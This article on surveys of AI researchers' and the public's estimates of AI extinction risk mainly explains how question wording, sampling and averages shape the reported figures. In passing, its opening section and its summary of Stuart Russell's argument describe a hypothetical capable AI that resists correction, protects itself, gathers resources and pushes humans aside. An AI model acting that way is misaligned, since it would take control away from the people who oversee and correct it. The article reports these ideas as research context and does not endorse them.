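# Public and expert opinion on AI extinction risk, and exhaustion with the subject

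## What the surveys ask and what "AI exhaustion" can mean

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Since 2008, researchers and pollsters have asked AI scientists, forecasters and the public about this risk, and the published figures range from less than 1% to nearly 75%. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it comes from differences in the questions, so a figure of 5% and a figure of 73% may not measure the same thing.

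AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work, and nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system the goals its makers intend. A capable enough system with the wrong goals might resist correction and push humans aside. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, take this risk seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, rejects it and argues that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom), often without giving a date or defining doom. Many surveys also group permanent loss of human control with extinction.

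Reports of exhaustion are less systematic than the survey data. Some come from people who work on AI risks and feel burnt out or hopeless, and others from people who are sick of hearing about AI.

### Four kinds of question

Pollsters approach the subject in four main ways:

- A concern question measures worry. Quinnipiac University asked Americans in September 2026: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"
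- A likelihood question in words offers a verbal scale. The polling firm Public First asked Americans that same month how great the risk is that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity, with answers such as "significant" and "almost certain".
- A likelihood question in numbers calls for a probability. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts leads, puts this to published AI researchers: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species?
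- A priority question measures salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things people care about or vote on. Gallup (2026) uses this one: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?"

The same person can appear to hold different views on AI extinction risk depending on the poll question. Imagine a teacher who puts the chance of extinction at 3%. Extinction is bad enough that 3% leaves her very concerned, so she is among the 73% whom Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted as very or somewhat concerned. But she would say no if asked whether extinction is likely, 3% if asked for a probability, and the cost of living if asked for the country's most important problem.

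The percentages also measure different things. Quinnipiac's 73% is a share of people, and it does not mean that Americans think extinction is more likely than not. The "five percent" that journalists often quote from surveys of AI researchers is the median probability among those who gave one, not the share of researchers who expect extinction.

Even careful writers do not always keep the types separate. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, took the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is defensible if "a risk" means any chance above zero, since the words "could potentially" require little more than that. The figure does not show how large a chance people have in mind.

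Answers on verbal scales are also hard to compare, because one person can call a risk "moderate" that another would call "significant". The majority in the Public First poll, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), depended on counting the 26% who chose "moderate".

Within a single survey, more people can call extinction from AI likely than treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. "Don't care" is a strong reading of that result, because the 6% excludes voters who rank AI third.

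Answers to priority questions also depend heavily on whether the pollster supplies a list. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that after the 2008 US election, 58% of voters picked the economy as their deciding issue when it was one of five options, but only 35% named it without a list. More people will probably pick AI from a list than name it in answer to Gallup's open question, whatever they think of AI.

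Psychology gives a reason to expect such gaps. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review centred on North America and Europe, distinguishes what people think about AI from what they feel and how they act, and warns that none of these translates directly into the others. Likelihood questions mostly measure what people think, and concern questions mostly measure what they feel. Priority questions come closest to measuring how people act, at least when they ask about votes.

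### Numbers that move with the form

Small changes in the answer format can shift a numerical probability, even though it looks like the most exact of the four. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans who gave a p(doom), read an argument about AI risk and gave the number again. Some typed a figure, some moved a slider, and some pressed buttons marked with ranges. The buttons drew substantially lower answers, perhaps because options such as "under 1%" made small numbers seem acceptable. The pollsters also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and respondents rated it the third most compelling of eleven. These results make it hard to believe that respondents were reporting a settled probability.

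Answers also depend on the conditions a question sets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, used the ESPAI question but replaced free numerical answers with ranges and added the assumption that AI development goes ahead largely unimpeded. If someone sees a 50% chance that humanity builds very advanced AI, a 10% chance of extinction if it does, and none if it doesn't, they should answer 10% with the assumption and 5% without it.

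Then there is the choice of average. Here are ten invented respondents, in order:

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 60%, 90%

The median is the middle value, here the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers, and it is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten, or 200 ÷ 10 = 20%. Two very worried people account for three quarters of the sum. Without the person who answered 90%, the mean drops to about 12% and the median stays at 5%. A newspaper could truthfully report that the typical respondent sees a one-in-twenty chance, that the average estimate is one in five, or that 40% of respondents put the chance at a tenth or more. The AI Impacts poll was similarly lopsided, with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. The median better describes the person in the middle, but it doesn't show how many people gave high answers, so it helps to have both.

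### Who answers, and how exact the result is

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a random sample, they draw addresses or telephone numbers by chance from a list that covers most of the population, and sometimes invite the people they reach to join a standing panel. They also draw samples from opt-in panels, which are made up of volunteers, many of whom signed up through adverts or for rewards.

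Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared the two kinds of sample in 2021. Pew gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults from three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in samples, and checked the answers against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys. The random panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from "bogus respondents", who say yes to nearly anything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% or 2% on the random panels.

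Careless answers distort a poll most when few people hold the belief it asks about. If 4% of people hold a belief and another 4% tick the box without reading, the poll's figure is double the true one. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison for this sort of reason. He cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% on Pew's random panel.

Random recruitment doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argued that a random sample is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. They work for a firm that sells both random and opt-in samples, so they have a stake in the question, but Pew's own test gives their argument some support. All three random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, and the opt-in samples did better.

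Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If adults under 30 make up a fifth of the population but a tenth of the sample, the pollster counts each of them twice. This works for traits that pollsters can compare with official figures, such as age or education. No census records how much Americans worry about AI, so if worried people are more willing to take part in AI surveys, weighting may not correct for this.

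The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, pollsters usually calculate it as

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so take *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000. Then 0.25 ÷ 1,000 is 0.00025, its square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or roughly 3 percentage points. A result of 50% therefore stands for something like 47% to 53%, and about one sample in twenty will miss by more than that. For a subgroup of 200 people the margin grows to 6.9 points. For the change between two separate polls of 1,000 it is about 4.4 points, so a rise of three points from one year to the next may be nothing.

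AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, adds that weighting can widen the margin substantially and that the margin does not apply to opt-in polls. Pollsters often report one anyway. Public First's online poll of 2,064 adults reported a margin of 2.2 points, which is what the formula gives without any adjustment for weighting. Even in good polls, the stated margin tends to understate the error. Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, noted that 55% of the polls in a professional review of the 2020 US election missed by more than their stated margin, and she described a proposal to double it.

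Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever the questioner puts forward, and is strongest among people who know little about the subject. It matters here because one of the best-known questions in this field has an agree/disagree format. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans in an earlier survey agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Respondents could agree that the risk should be a priority without having to choose it over anything else.

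Acquiescence could inflate such a result by several points. When YouGov randomly split a British sample and asked about government help for Ukraine, 22% and 24% of the groups given agree/disagree versions said the government was doing too little, compared with 17% of the group given a neutral version. A shift of five to seven points would not overturn a majority of 59 to 26, but most people have firmer views on Ukraine than on AI extinction, so the effect could well be larger for AI. Mixing statements that point in opposite directions is a partial remedy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether they agreed with both warnings and dismissals, such as the claim that human-level AI is too far off to worry about.

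### Burnout and "AI exhaustion"

The World Health Organization, in *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". Its three features are exhaustion, growing distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The WHO does not classify burnout as a medical condition and applies the term only to work.

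"AI exhaustion", like "AI fatigue", is a loose label with no established scale to measure it. People use these phrases to mean at least four different things.

One meaning of "AI exhaustion" is burnout and hopelessness among AI safety workers, the people whose job is to reduce severe risks from AI through research, policy or advocacy. These are different states, and hopelessness about the future is not among the WHO's three marks of burnout. A worker can burn out while thinking extinction very unlikely, or expect the worst and still work with energy and skill.

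Researchers and engineers also complain of the strain of keeping up with a field in which knowledge quickly goes out of date. Office workers describe being overloaded when they must check the output of AI tools, switch between them and produce more in the same hours. Neither problem depends on a belief in extinction risk, and either could lead to burnout in the WHO's sense if it went on long enough.

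Someone who is annoyed by another AI button in a phone app, or who skips another article about the end of the world, does not have burnout as the WHO defines it. Polls on salience don't measure this kind of public weariness. A voter who leaves AI off a list of top problems may be tired of the subject, but may also never have thought much about it, or may be more worried about rent.

### How coverage could matter

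News stories may affect these opinions through what media researchers call agenda-setting and framing. *Agenda-Setting, Priming, and Framing*, by Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, says agenda-setting occurs when more coverage of an issue leads people to see that issue as more important. Framing concerns how coverage shapes the way people understand an issue. A month of front pages about AI might move it up Gallup's list without changing anyone's p(doom). Two stories could give AI the same amount of attention but push concern in opposite directions if one presents extinction warnings as a marketing trick and the other presents them as the confession of worried engineers.

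The informal AI Impacts poll suggests that framing may affect how people respond to arguments for AI risk. When the pollsters printed counterarguments beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their p(doom) after reading, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the main round of 500 people, which did not include the counterarguments, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The first group was very small, and the pollsters did not carefully check their analysis for errors.

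## 2008 to 2021: the first estimates

In July 2008, people attending the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford filled in an informal survey about disasters that might strike before 2100. For each kind of disaster, they gave their "best guess at the chance" that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported median answers of 10%, 5% and 5% for "superintelligent AI". The 5% for extinction was the highest on the list, tied with the figure for molecular nanotechnology weapons and ahead of those for all wars (4%), the worst engineered pandemic (2%) and nuclear war (1%). The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

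The median estimate for nuclear war was 10% for a billion deaths but only 1% for extinction, so respondents apparently thought humanity would survive most such wars. For AI, the two medians were the same, which suggests that the typical respondent expected an AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone else too.

These data are weak. Sandberg and Bostrom did not give the number of respondents, and they left out blank answers although some blanks may have meant zero. They advised treating the results with caution. The respondents had also chosen to attend a four-day conference on global catastrophes, and most later expert surveys have a similar self-selection problem.

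### Conference-goers and technical researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found one much older precedent. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about, among other things, the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie reported no probabilities, and the takeover he asked about would not necessarily kill anyone.

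Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume that it will exist at some point. They asked: "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" to mean either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so this outcome covers more than extinction.

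They invited 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe differed a lot between the groups:

- 24% among people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (72 of 111 answered)
- 18% among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 of 88)
- 8% among the 100 most cited AI authors (29 of 100)
- 6% among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 of 250)

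The mean probability across all respondents was 18%. A news item from the computer security company Sophos, *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015), wrongly reported that average as the share of experts who expected such a threat.

The overall mean also depends on the mix of groups. Weighted by number of answers, the mean is about 22% for the conference-goers and about 7% for the two technical groups. The conference-goers supplied 115 of the 170 answers, which raised the overall mean.

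All these estimates are conditional on high-level machine intelligence being developed. When an earlier question asked for the year by which this would be 90% likely, 28 respondents answered "never". For anyone who doubts it will happen, the overall risk would be lower than the figure they gave.

### Wider samples of researchers and the public

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which was intended to reach AI researchers with no special interest in the risk. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation email offered payment and did not mention the survey's subject.

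The outcome question was close to Müller and Bostrom's. The researchers assumed that high-level machine intelligence will exist, defined this time as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they again divided 100% among five outcomes to answer "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity in the long run. The median for "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, compared with 20% for "extremely good". Because of the "e.g.", respondents could also count disasters that leave survivors.

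Grace wrote that a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction, estimated by people who know the technology, deserved special attention. She added that it could turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something", and other answers in the same survey give reason to worry about that. Some respondents estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence within twenty years, and their median was 10%. Others first considered several specific jobs, then estimated the chance that machines could do all jobs within twenty years. Their median was 0.01%, a thousand times lower for nearly the same event.

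The researchers' other answers suggest mild concern. They read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a capable system with slightly wrong goals would protect itself and gather resources to pursue them. About 70% said the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

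In June 2018, YouGov put a similar question to 2,000 American adults for Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Zhang and Dafoe worked at the Center for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research group. The question began "Suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day", and respondents picked the long-run outcome they expected for humanity. About 12% chose "extremely bad", with possible human extinction, and another 22% chose "on balance bad". A good or extremely good outcome was expected by 26%, and 18% didn't know.

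The public's 12% is a share of people who each picked a single outcome, so it can't be compared directly with the researchers' mean probabilities. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the same report, gives the researchers' mean probability of an extremely bad outcome in 2016 as 9%. An American who saw a 9% chance of extinction would probably have picked something milder. It is safer to conclude that the public was gloomier overall, since the researchers gave an extremely good outcome a mean probability of 27%.

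Zhang and Dafoe also asked about fifteen global risks before saying anything else about AI. Each respondent rated five chosen at random, and 573 people rated "harmful consequences of AI". Their mean estimate of its likelihood within ten years was 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the fifteen. The estimates were 69% for natural disasters and 68% for cyber attacks. AI scored 2.29 out of 4 on severity, and only the failure to address climate change scored lower.

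Zhang and Dafoe advised against taking the 45% chance of serious harm to at least a tenth of the world's population at face value, because respondents may have drifted towards the middle of the answer scale. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. They suggested that AI may have ranked low because Americans did not see it as a serious global risk, or because they expected the danger to be more than ten years away. The second explanation fits better with the 12% who expected an extremely bad outcome, though the median respondent also gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028.

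### Safety specialists and the selection problem

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were at, or had recently left, organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it might have been, for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% for "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and 30% for AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

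Neither question mentions extinction. One respondent noted that the wording could cover a wonderful future that merely fell short of an even better one, and said a narrower reading would have lowered their answer. Bensinger also warned that people who knew his views might have moved their answers closer to his. Yet he had overestimated how worried his colleagues were. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk like the one in his first question above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in roughly that group did.

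Another team surveyed 75 researchers from an overlapping set of organisations and released its results the same year. The median answer was 10%, lower than in Bensinger's survey, although the question was broader, covering any existential catastrophe due to AI, including deliberate misuse. The difference may partly reflect who responded, since MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey but only 1 of 43 in the other. The answer format may also have affected the results, because the second team's respondents chose from a menu with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%.

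The estimates up to 2021 line up like this:

| Who answered | Outcome | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk conference (Sandberg and Bostrom) | AI kills everyone by 2100 | not given | not given | 5% |
| Conference groups (Müller and Bostrom) | Existential catastrophe | 115 | about 22% | not given |
| Technical groups (Müller and Bostrom) | Existential catastrophe | 55 | about 7% | not given |
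| Machine learning authors (Grace and colleagues) | Extremely bad, e.g. extinction | 352 | 9% | 5% |
| Safety specialists (Bensinger, second question) | Future drastically worse | 44 | about 40% | 30% |
| Safety specialists (second team) | Existential catastrophe | 75 | 23% | 10% |

Müller and Bostrom's survey gives the cleanest comparison because all their groups answered the same question. The conference-goers' mean was about three times the technical researchers'. The mean for Bensinger's specialists was more than four times that of the machine learning authors, but part of that gap must come from his broader wording.

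Much of the difference probably reflects who enters each group. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world is unlikely to make a career of preventing it, so a survey of safety staff will find high estimates whether or not the risk is high. The specialists may still be right, since they have usually thought about the question for longer, and some may have become worried because of what they learned. Selection also affects machine learning, because a researcher who comes to believe the field could kill everyone has a reason to leave it. None of these surveys can separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of selection.

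People also select themselves by deciding whether to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, and three did. Those three did not expect high-level machine intelligence to arrive especially late, but three answers are weak evidence. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the dates they predicted, not their views on catastrophe.

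In the worst case for the 2016 survey, all 1,282 researchers who did not respond would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. The mean for all 1,634 would then be 352 × 9% ÷ 1,634, or about 2%, and the median would be zero.

That extreme is very unlikely. Most people invited could not have known that the survey would mention extinction, and only 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Even if all of those 8% were very worried about extinction, removing them would shift the median only to what had been the 46th percentile. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that in the 2023 round, respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. Selective replies therefore probably don't account for the 5%, though selective entry into the field remains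 a good explanation for much of the gap between researchers and specialists.

### What people believed by 2021

An August episode of the SSC Podcast (2021), an audio version of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gathered most of these numbers in one place. It put the earlier estimates at around 20% for philosophers and other speculative thinkers and around 7% for ordinary technical researchers. It described the 2016 result as 5% of experts predicting catastrophe, the same mistake Sophos had made six years earlier.

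Researchers in general seemed to see a small chance of disaster, while people who worked on the risk saw a much larger one. The specialists also disagreed widely with each other. On Bensinger's first question, one answered 1.9% and another 98%.

Most of the public had barely thought about AI. Zhang and Dafoe cited a 2017 poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with it, and a European survey from the same year in which fewer than half of EU residents had heard, read or seen anything about it in the previous twelve months. In their own survey, only 36% of the people asked which products use AI picked Google Search.

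## Surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, and the dispute over "five percent"

The researchers' median of 5% dates from the 2016 survey. AI Impacts reports that the paper on that survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, but its abstract covered only when machines would reach various milestones. The 5% figure spread after Katja Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 and got the same median both times. In 2023, five *New York Times* pieces cited the 2022 survey, as did *The Economist*, *Vox* and *Politico*. The 2023 results came out in January 2024, and according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines all reported, in similar terms, that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

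### How the team found and questioned researchers

For the 2022 survey, Grace's team listed everyone who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences the year before, split the list at random with another group running its own survey, and emailed about 4,271 people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies, some partial, between 12 June and 3 August, a response rate of 17%. The survey closed before ChatGPT's release that November and the public excitement about chatbots that followed.

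The 2023 round was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, added three more conferences and a journal, and collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in any of the six venues in 2022. They found addresses for 20,066 and put about a tenth of these people into a pilot, offering half of them $50 or an equal donation and the other half nothing. Those offered payment responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid half of the pilot. The team sent at least four reminders and closed the survey on 24 October 2023, less than two weeks after the first invitations. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

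The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. Software assigned questions at random, so nobody saw all of them, and the team could cover more subjects and test different wordings on comparable groups. Nearly everyone estimated the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence by dividing 100% among the same five outcomes as in 2016. Near the end, each person got one of three questions about extinction. About half estimated the chance that AI advances ever cause extinction. The rest were split evenly between a version about losing control of AI and a version limited to the next 100 years.

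### What the researchers answered

In 2022 respondents gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14%. A quarter of them put the chance at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. A 2019 survey by another team found a median of 2% using a similar question with different wording.

These are the results from 2023:

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
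|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence, assumed to exist, has an "extremely bad" impact, e.g. extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

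On the general question about impact, 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. On the three extinction questions, 41% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance, and the share was highest on the question about losing control.

Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. More than half of the respondents who were asked about other people's fears said that concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Asked what pace of progress would make them most hopeful about humanity's future, 38% chose a faster one and 35% a slower one.

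The evidence that researchers became less worried between the two rounds is mixed. On the general question, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But the mean for extinction from AI advances barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

In both rounds, respondents gave higher estimates for extinction caused by losing control of AI than for extinction caused by AI advances in general. These estimates are inconsistent, because the first event is a case of the second and so can't be more probable. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be noise, since different people had answered each question, or the result of a common mental shortcut that makes a more specific story seem more likely. Noise is a poor explanation for the 2023 result, which came from larger samples. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, and given how widely the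 answers spread, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Some respondents may also have read the question about control as asking what would happen if control failed.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

A much bigger inconsistency appears in the forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work. As in 2016, some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and others for "full automation of labor", which covers every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time. The combined forecasts gave each a 50% chance by these years:

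| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do "every task" moved 13 years earlier. Asking about "occupation" instead of "task" changed the date by about five times as much.

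Grace and colleagues do not know why the two versions drew different answers. Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the occupation version, respondents first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be one of the last that machines would be able to do. This may have reminded them of what machines couldn't yet do. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question was only about whether machines could do the work.

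The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

The extinction estimates look steadier than the dates, with all four medians at 5% or 10%. But all four questions asked for a percentage, and the answer format may matter more than the wording. In one experiment, college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk from AI as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who gave a percentage.

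If AI researchers are like those graduates, 5% could be an accident of the format, but Grace doubts it. She argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts at a tiny number. And people who have thought a lot about the subject, and have probably come across other small probabilities, do not give lower figures. Her last two points come from the survey data, and the rest is a reasonable guess about how people fill in boxes. Asking AI researchers for odds would be a better test.

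### Loaded questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also thought almost any answer to such a question could be turned into an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey's question about extinction did not specify how AI would cause it.

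Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. This defends the choice of topic, but Dietterich also objected to how the questions were asked. In the FAQ, Grace adds that half of the respondents answered questions about risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Comparing their answers on extinction with those of the other half would show whether the order of the questions raised people's estimates.

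The results partly address Dietterich's point about assumptions. Of the four questions, only the general one tells people to assume high-level machine intelligence, and it produced the lowest mean. The comparison is imperfect because the general question also had a different format, with five outcomes whose probabilities had to add up to 100%, but there is no sign that the assumption inflated the 5% figure.

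Some researchers suspect that money shaped the survey, because AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while secretly adding bias elsewhere. She also points out that she has written a long case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. The team has published the anonymised answers, so outsiders can check the analysis.

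### Who did not answer

The response rate was 15%, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply than others. Such selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the extinction question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, and their median answer was about 50%. The changes to the question and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the tenfold difference, but probably not all of it.

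Grace defends the 15% response rate mostly by comparing it with those of other surveys. She cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect only about 10%. A recent survey of AI researchers that recruited in a similar way got 4%. By comparison, 15% is respectable, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

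Her dropout figures are more useful. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. If unconcerned researchers had quit in disgust at the extinction questions, more people should have dropped out.

The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her own invitation, as she does most emails from strangers that ask for work. She told Scientific American that the survey would attract junior people who get less email, and the citation figures support her. The low response rate from industry matters less for the 5% than it might, because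 respondents in industry and in academia gave the same median for extinction.

Mitchell also criticized the team for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences. Their authors might see the risks quite differently, but these data can't show whether they do.

On the three extinction questions, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines had a median of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. An appendix table in the 2023 paper shows 71% of the first group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which makes the gap look far larger. That figure can't be right, because another table lists the same group's median for that outcome as 5%.

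A few people refuse on principle, as Dietterich did. In a later round, twelve people who had declined the survey explained why, and two mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace thinks objectors might make up about a tenth of non-respondents at most. If they do, about 1,570 of the 18,459 people reached would be objectors. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who responded, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the answers received, which Grace calculates is still 5%.

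### "5% of researchers"

The SSC Podcast mistook the median for a share of experts. Making the same mistake with the 2023 results would greatly understate how common the concern is. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

The January 2024 headlines, as *Scientific American* described them, avoided that mistake, but "wipe out humanity" is still too narrow, since all four questions also covered outcomes with survivors. Grace admits that nobody knows how respondents divided their 5% among these outcomes. Some wrote in dangers other than extinction, and she says that AI researchers often seem more worried about those. She counts this ambiguity among the survey's weaknesses and agrees that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. Her own summary, which is accurate but too long for most headlines,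 is that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language-technology researchers in May and June 2022. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) did report the share who thought it "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed, at least weakly. The figure was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority.

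Michael and colleagues thought the 36% figure understated serious concern about AI, because some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war. But "plausible" is a weak word, and a researcher could reasonably agree whether they saw a 2% or a 60% chance of such a catastrophe. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make "decisions" at all, since people choose how to train and use them.

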